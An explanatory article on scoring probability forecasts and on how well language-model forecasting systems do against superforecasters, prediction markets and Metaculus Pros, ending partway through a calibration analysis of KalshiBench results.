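# Language Models' Probability Estimates: Their Calibration on Forecasting and Catastrophe Questions, and Whether to Weight Them by Track Record

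## What makes a probability estimate good, and how is it scored?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text it receives. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, to estimate the probability that, for example, a central bank will cut interest rates next month or a pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity. Meteorologists, psychologists and economists worked out how to grade probability forecasts decades before language models existed, and researchers have applied those methods to the models with few changes.

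A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability estimate was good. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, 30% may still have been the best estimate available that morning. Grading therefore requires many forecasts on questions that have resolved, meaning that their outcomes are known.

Studies usually compare a model's forecasts with human ones. Superforecasters are people researchers selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. In *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems, the blogger accelxr attributes much of their advantage to a routine of breaking the question into parts, starting from the base rate, and revising in small steps. The base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. If incumbents won 60 of the last 100 comparable elections, a forecast for the next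 one starts near 60%. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out only if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a one-dollar contract can be read as a probability of about 70%. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting platform that many studies draw on, submit probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines them into a community forecast.

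### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability happen. Discrimination, which the scoring literature calls resolution, is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

A forecaster can have calibration or discrimination without the other. Suppose that 45 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who answers 45% to every question is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A second forecaster gives 60% to each of the 45 events that happen and 40% to each of the 55 that do not. This forecaster separates the events perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the events given 60% always happen and those given 40% never do. A reader who knew this pattern could treat 60% as near-certainty.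 No such adjustment could make the first forecaster's estimates useful for telling which events will happen, because they are all the same.

Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, which for yes-or-no questions means how close its probability is to 0 or 100%. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. Unlike calibration, sharpness doesn't depend on what happened. Anyone can produce sharp forecasts by writing down 1% or 99%, so sharpness alone doesn't show that forecasts are good.

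### The Brier score and the log score

The most common score in forecasting research is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted one that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest.

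The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With a minus sign in front, lower is again better:

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 50% receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 99%, 6.9 for 99.9%, and infinite for 100%. The Brier penalty for the same mistakes never exceeds 1.

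Both scores are strictly proper: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe, and any other report makes it worse. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the reported probability p, and the first is zero only when p = q. The expected penalty under the log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest only at p = q. Using the absolute difference between probability and outcome as the penalty would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

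A proper score guarantees that the best possible forecaster gets the best score in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose 95% of a large set of events happen. A forecaster who says 99% for every event gets a better Brier score (0.049) than one who says 88% (0.052), but a worse log score (0.240 against 0.227), because the log score penalises the few misses at 99% so heavily. This also makes the log score volatile on small samples, where, as accelxr notes, one confident mistake can dominate the total and a cautious forecaster may shade answers towards 50%. The Brier score, by contrast, barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, a weakness that matters a good deal for very rare events.

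### Splitting the Brier score

One number for overall quality hides why a forecaster did well or badly. Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score divides into parts that correspond to calibration and discrimination. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that group k holds a share wₖ of the questions, all with the stated probability pₖ, and let oₖ be the fraction of them that happened. With ō for the fraction that happened over the whole set,

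Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term penalizes poor calibration. The second, discrimination, is subtracted because it improves the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the questions. It equals the score of someone who always states the base rate of the set, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats it as the benchmark a useful forecaster has to beat. Some papers, such as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), combine the last two terms into one called refinement.

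Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, assigning a probability of 80% to 50 of them and 20% to the other 50. In the first group, 35 events happen, and in the second group, 10 do. The first group contributes 35 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64 = 11 to the total squared error and the second contributes 10 × 0.64 + 40 × 0.04 = 8, so the Brier score is 19/100, or 0.19.

The forecaster's score of 0.19 can be split into these three parts. Events given 80% happened 70% of the time, a gap of 0.1 on half the questions, and events given 20% happened 20% of the time. The calibration penalty is therefore 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Overall, 45% of the events happened, and each group's frequency is 0.25 away from that average, so discrimination is 0.25² = 0.0625. Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The total is 0.005 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.19. The forecaster's advantage over the base rate comes from telling likely events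 from unlikely ones. Replacing the 80% forecasts with 70% would make the calibration perfect but lower the score only to 0.185.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the division to strictly proper scores in general, for questions with any finite number of possible answers. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) writes out the version for the log score, which replaces the squared gaps with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

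The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, a person who answers 5% every time scores 0.0475, which is far better than the 0.19 above, despite showing no discrimination. Gneiting and Raftery accept direct comparison only on exactly the same set of questions. A common remedy is the skill score, which rescales results so that a reference forecast, usually the base rate, gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. The forecaster who scored 0.19 has a skill score of 1 − 0.19/0.2475, or about 0.23. Skill scores are not strictly proper, but Murphy showed that for the Brier version the benefit of misreporting fades as the number of forecasts grows.

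### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often report calibration on its own, as the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |observed frequency in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|

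In the example, the gap is 0.10 on half the questions and 0 on the other half, so the ECE is 0.05. Comparing other ways of answering the same 100 questions shows that this figure is a poor measure of skill.

| Answers to the 100 questions | Calibration penalty | Discrimination | Brier score | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to one half, 20% to the other | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.19 | 0.570 | 0.05 |
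| Always 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.688 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.05 |
| 60% to all that happen, 40% to all that do not | 0.16 | 0.2475 | 0.16 | 0.511 | 0.40 |

Always answering 45% gives a perfect ECE but a worse Brier score than the forecaster in the first row. Always answering 50% gives the same ECE as that forecaster. *Automated Oracle* describes a constant 50% as perfectly calibrated, which is true only when half the events happen. The last row has by far the worst ECE but the best Brier and log scores. A low ECE is useful because it means that a user can take the probabilities at face value, but it doesn't measure whether they distinguish one question from another.

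ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. In a bin from 60% to 80%, for example, half the forecasts might be 62% and come true 72% of the time, while the other half are 78% and come true 68% of the time. Every forecast is off by ten points, but the mean forecast and the overall frequency are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

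Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds so few forecasts that chance alone can create gaps between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made five forecasts at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would have an average ECE of about 0.15 by chance. With 2,500 forecasts instead of 25, it would be about 0.014. Simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of the binned estimate becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the data. The bound on this bias in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes eight times as many forecasts.

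These warnings matter most for forecasting studies, which have to wait for questions to resolve and often have few of them. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four language models 25 questions in each of six subject areas and reported ECEs for OpenAI's GPT-5 that ranged from 0.09 on geopolitics to 0.26 on sports. With only 25 questions per area, chance could account for much of that spread. The choice of estimator matters less when data are plentiful. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had between 734 and 1,155 quiz questions per test, and switching between four estimators of calibration error changed their comparisons by no more than 0.027 on average.

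### Getting a probability out of a language model

Every score above takes the stated probability as given. That is straightforward for a person, but a language model can produce several numbers that could each be treated as its probability, and they often differ.

The most direct way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one in the prompt. Researchers call the model's written answer verbalized confidence. These numbers tend to be coarse and high. Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which models' stated confidence in their answers fell mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly on multiples of five. The form of the request also affects the estimates. Jhang compared asking for one estimate with asking for five candidate estimates and a weight for each, using 15 model set-ups and a set of everyday inferences. The weighted version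 reduced the share of answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 set-ups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. The inferences have no recorded outcomes, so the experiment cannot show whether the less extreme estimates were better calibrated.

A second method uses the model's token probabilities instead of a number it writes. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. A researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token of the answer. If "Yes" has 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest on other wordings, rescaling the pair to sum to one gives 75%. For longer answers, one can multiply the probabilities of successive tokens, or take their geometric mean so that answers are not penalized for length. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) defines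 a variant called P(True), which gives the model its own finished answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

The third method is to ask the model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in its output, and calculate the share of runs that end in "Yes". This can approximate the token probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the share also reflects how much that reasoning varies between runs.

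Some methods combine the probability a model writes with its token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a decimal number, then averages over the ten digits that could come next, weighting each by its token probability. If 7 has a probability of 0.6 and 8 has 0.4, and each digit stands for the middle of its range, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.79. This smooths out the clustering on round numbers, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recommends a similar step for the same purpose. The forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) likewise weighs all the probabilities the model might have written instead of keeping only the most likely one.

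Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that these numbers differ because they measure different things. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model trained to give correct answers should always predict "heads", because that is right most often. The token probability of "heads" and its share of repeated samples then both approach 100%, although the chance of heads is still 60%. A model that merely continues text reproduces what people write, and people write about the unusual. Text describes bananas as green more often than their actual color would warrant, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. On this argument, only an explicitly reported probability is meant to estimate the event's actual chance. Wagner and Abend call much of the reported overconfidence in token probabilities a category error.

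The argument convincingly explains what each number should mean, but it does not show that the stated number is more accurate in practice, and Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above the share of correct answers and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same test items. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found that token probabilities were consistently better calibrated than stated ones in its multiple-choice tests. In 2023, Tian and colleagues had concluded that stated probabilities were better calibrated.

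Kim and Kang offer a reason for the disagreement. They took five open models' answers to questions from four quiz datasets, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a confidence. The context also changed how answers ranked by token confidence, so it affected discrimination as well as calibration. Kim and Kang measured discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC for token confidence rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset,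 the context determined which of the two methods had the lower ECE. A claim that one method is better is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

Unlike the outcomes of future events, the answers to quiz questions may have appeared in a model's training data. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, compared stated and token-based confidence on Metaculus questions and found that neither was clearly better. Their models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the study scored them against the community forecast instead of the outcome, so a good score would have meant agreement with the crowd.

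A Brier score can be wrong because a model's stated confidence was misinterpreted. Karkar and Chopra asked their models for YES or NO and a confidence between 0 and 1, and their Brier score treats that confidence as the probability of YES. In one printed example, a model answers NO with 0.34, apparently meaning a 34% chance of YES. In another, the answer is NO with 0.85, apparently meaning 85% certainty of NO. Treating 0.85 as the probability of YES gives this correct answer a penalty of 0.72 instead of 0.02. This kind of error seems to have affected the results. On geopolitics, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 88% of questions correctly but received a Brier score of 0.40. The score could not have exceeded 0.34 if every YES had come with a probability of at least 50% and every NO with one of at most 50%.

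## How accurate are language models' forecasts compared with people's and markets'?

By late 2026, the best forecasting systems built on language models were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. It is less clear whether either can beat prediction market prices. The forecasting systems add search, tools, several model calls or further training to a language model. A bare model, which has only its prompt and what it learned in training, does worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that followed conversations with forecasting researchers, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized systems.

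### Tests on questions that have already resolved

The quickest way to measure accuracy is a backtest, in which researchers ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends, so they can score the answers the same day. But the model may have access to the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ForecastBench* that training cutoff dates are usually estimates, and that later stages of training can add newer information. Search can also expose the answers. A system told to read only pages from before 1 March may still find an article that its publisher updated in April, or one that the search engine has misdated.

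Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions that have already resolved, and one of them asks whether a government will fall before 2030. That question could have resolved early only if the government fell, so the answer must be yes.

Small leaks matter because many claims of parity with people depend on small differences. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.108 for a forecasting system and 0.111 for the superforecaster median, on two sets of questions that had already resolved. The developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were spread randomly across results, a system that read 20 results per question would encounter at least one on about 28% of questions. Most of these leaks might be harmless, but if they gave away the answer on 3% of questions, they could account for the system's whole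 lead. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, but acknowledged that it was too small to distinguish their system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

In 2024, Phan and colleagues reported that their system had beaten the Metaculus crowd on 177 resolved questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The system was ahead only after recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities by a rule learned from past errors; its score before that was 0.0999. The researchers did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. An informal check on a different set of questions did not reproduce the result.

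Backtests are still useful for building systems. The Hindustan Times notes that developers can rerun a system on snapshots of past data as often as they like to see which changes help, whereas a human forecaster cannot forget what happened. Live questions are safer for comparing systems with people, although researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Software adds new questions to a pool every night. Every two weeks the Institute draws a set from the pool, and entrants have 24 hours to forecast the answers.

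Half of the questions are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates from data series on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and economic statistics. For one template, forecasters estimate the probability that the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years ahead. The overall score is the average of a forecaster's market score and dataset score.

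Each market question comes with the price or crowd forecast from the day the Institute drew the set, ten days before the deadline. Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard can use this number and any tools they like.

Karger and colleagues collected the human baseline in July 2024. They recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and asked each to answer 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, participants could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and the Institute scores the median.

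Those superforecasters never answered the questions that current systems answer, so the Institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day of the deadline from the forecaster's Brier score. A forecaster who scores 0.08 on questions where the market scored 0.10 gets an adjusted score of −0.02. One who scores 0.05 where the market scored 0.04 gets +0.01, which is worse despite the lower raw score. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the performance of the models that answered them.

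In March 2026, the Institute began to publish results on a scale called the Brier Index, where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score + C))

For market questions, C is the average squared error of the market price over the whole pool of questions. Adding C back puts the adjusted scores on the ordinary Brier scale, where perfect foresight gives an index of 100 and forecasting 50% on every question gives 50.

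*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous forum author, calculates the superforecasters' market score. On their 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Adding C, which was 0.0769, gives 0.0596, so their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596), or about 75.6.

Their index had been 80.3 in April, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. C had risen by 37% because the pool had gained questions on which market prices were further from the outcome. Index values are therefore comparable only if they are from the same date.

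### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

In the first round, the superforecaster median had a Brier score of 0.096. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the market price in its prompt and 0.136 without it. The median of a survey of the general public scored 0.121. Giving the models retrieved news articles did not improve their accuracy. For market questions that were still open, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the latest crowd forecast, so these early scores partly measured agreement with the crowd.

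Models did especially badly when they had to judge two events together, such as the chance of both a recession and a record stock market. Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' score on such pairs at 0.076, against 0.130 for the best model. They calculated the human figure by assuming the two events were independent, which probably understates how well people could have done. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Institute later found that models also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

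Forecasting systems narrowed the human lead after the Institute opened the test to outside entrants in October 2025. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two systems, from xAI and Cassi AI, were 0.017 Brier points behind the superforecasters. xAI gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model web search and a programming tool, and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI's system generated search queries, filtered the results, collected forecasts from several models, and used another model to turn them into a final estimate.

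For market questions, Cassi's system then compared its estimate with the market price and let a model revise the estimate if the two differed a lot. This improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half its remaining gap to the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

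For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These p-values do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because ForecastBench had only 57 market questions on the human side and could easily miss a modest difference. The Forecasting Research Institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

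The Institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, the parity claim rests on forecasts 39 people made in July 2024.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has challenged the comparison twice. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* described problems with the test's design in April 2026, and *Not So Fast* responded to the parity claim in July. The company has a commercial interest, but most of its objections concern features of the test that anyone can check.

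Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human score is not updated. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The age of the human score makes the comparison unfair only if superforecasters have improved since, which they may have, because they can now use AI tools too. Developers have also had two years to study the format and sources of the dataset questions, which the superforecasters were seeing for the first time.

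The age of the baseline would also matter if the difficulty adjustment did not correct for changes in the questions. Dominus tested this for market questions. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is close to 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could make them look more skilled. Correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this particular problem seems minor. The check does not cover dataset questions.

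Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", although they could read and discuss each other's forecasts during the group stage. The company's stronger point is that its paid work usually involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can revise their estimates as news arrives. ForecastBench averaged about eight and recorded no later revisions. The parity claim therefore applies to a small group with limited time, and a larger team might have done better.

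Using the median human forecast also helps the humans, because a group's median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* asked why a single model should have to compete with a crowd. The objection is reasonable for models used on their own, but it matters less for the leading forecasting systems, which combine several forecasts themselves.

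The two organizations also disagree about what market questions measure. The Institute considers them the better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some can be answered from records, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July ever measured. The more serious concern is that the entrants see a market price. Good Judgment cites the Institute's own finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model's forecast was identical to the price on 26 of 122 questions.

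### What would copying the market price score?

A forecaster who copied the market price on the day of the deadline would have an adjusted score of zero, because the Institute subtracts that price's error. With C at 0.0769, the forecaster's Brier Index would be 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher. Copying it would give a Brier Index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9.

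| Forecaster on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bare models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Bare models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's forecasting system | 76.6 |

The bare models in the table are those the Institute runs itself, on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they do barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They do much better when given the price, but would have done better still by copying it. Copying scores so well partly because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which means traders consider the outcome nearly certain.

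Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries would seem to beat the market by luck alone, so Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the reported findings. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The test compares the 442 with the price on the day of the deadline, not the older price they were shown, so it does not establish Dominus's claim that they did worse than the older price. An entry that copied the older price would score about 0.0076 worse than the newer one, so some of the 442 may have matched or beaten the price they were shown. The public leaderboard allows a direct comparison with the older price. On it, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than copying that price would have, although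 this count does not allow for luck.

Before the correction, two entries beat the newer price: Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because the Institute and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard. The evidence that people can improve on the market price is therefore suggestive, and the evidence that an AI system can is weaker than its p-value implies.

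A system with forecasts close to the market price did not necessarily copy it, because a good independent forecaster would often agree with a good market. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

The Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system against markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, according to a summary by Good Judgment. The system matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment reports that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covers fewer than 15 decisions. It was also a backtest, so the outcomes were already known, although the newspaper took steps to keep them from the system.

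### Metaculus bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at about the same time, so it doesn't need to adjust for question difficulty. Its *FutureEval* program ranks models that all use a fixed prompt and runs tournaments for forecasting systems, called bots. In each season's tournament, a team of ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site, answers some of the same questions as the bots. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts, so they cannot copy them.

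To form the opposing team, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. It combines the members' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and computes a head-to-head score:

Score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5.

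| Season | Average score of the bot team | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not reported here; p = 0.935 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 result, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer one. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did on a typical question. By summer 2026, the difference was about 0.3%. In July 2026, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus for the claim that Pros led every season by a large margin, but the next two sets of results made that claim out of date.

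The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its interval runs from a Pro lead of about 5% to a bot lead of about 2% in the probability given to the actual outcome. A large human advantage on this kind of question is now unlikely, but a small lead for either side remains possible. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while each bot had to submit its forecast in the last hour and a half.

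Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six of the top ten in summer, including the top four. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far behind the team of ten, so combining bots indiscriminately did not help.

Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which share one prompt and differ mainly in the model. Most receive a summary of recent news and average five forecasts, so they are minimal forecasting systems rather than bare models. Their best finishes were second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. As models have improved, developers seem to have gained more from adding search and aggregation. The model still matters, though, and in all eight pairs of Metaculus bots that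 used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, the one that reasoned more scored higher.

When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that models with the standard prompt could pass the site's community forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes these models as still approaching the community forecast in May. The near-tie with the Pros in 2026 came from the more elaborate systems.

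### The 2026 Metaculus Cup and the role of luck

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and bots. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

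The Cup has only about fifty questions, so the order at the top is weak evidence of which entrant is best. Metaculus' spring bot tournament gives a rough idea of how much luck could affect the scores. Its ten leading bots competed on 297 questions, and the 95% intervals around their average scores were about 8.5 points wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with 50 questions the intervals would be about 2.4 times as wide, or 21 points.

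de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows the Cup's leaderboard on 20 August. The leader had 661 points and the entrant in fifth place had 533, which over fifty questions is a difference of about 2.5 points per question. If that were their true difference in skill, the better one would finish ahead only about two times in three. This is an approximation, since Cup scores depend on forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, while the bot tournament scores only the forecast standing when the question closes.

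The standings changed quickly. People held second and third place on 20 August but finished third and fourth. FutureSearch, the startup that came fifth, had not been in the top five two weeks earlier. Preseen, another startup, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in summer. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, counted five AI systems in the top ten in August. Strong results from several separate systems are better evidence of general progress than one win. However, the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

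## When a model says 70%, does it happen 70% of the time?

A forecasting system can match superforecasters on the Brier score and still give miscalibrated probabilities, because the score combines calibration with discrimination. Most studies that measure calibration separately have tested bare models without search. They generally find overconfidence, with stated probabilities too close to 0 or 100%. The measured size of the error depends heavily on how the researchers define confidence.

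### KalshiBench and the meaning of "confidence"

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and 40% resolved yes. The models could not use search. Each answered yes or no and then gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". The prompt told the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

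The models were about equally accurate, with 64% to 69% of answers correct, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) ranged from 0.120 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. Nel concluded that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

However, Nel's request for a number can be misread in the same way as Karkar and Chopra's. A model that gives an event a 10% chance may answer "no" and write 90, meaning 90% confidence in that answer. Nel's ECE would treat this as a 90% chance of yes.

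Nel's tables show that this happened often. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote only one number below 50. In the calibration table's "accuracy" column, GPT-5.2's entries add up to 121 questions, which is the number that resolved yes, not the 196 that the model answered correctly.

Comparing the number of "no" answers with the number of low probabilities gives a minimum count of mismatches for each model:

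| Model | Published ECE | "No" answers with a number of 50 or more | Mean confidence in own answer | Correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | at least 14 of 191 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | at least 162 of 204 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | at least 111 of 228 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | at least 141 of 211 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
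| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 0.395 | at least 230 of 231 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |

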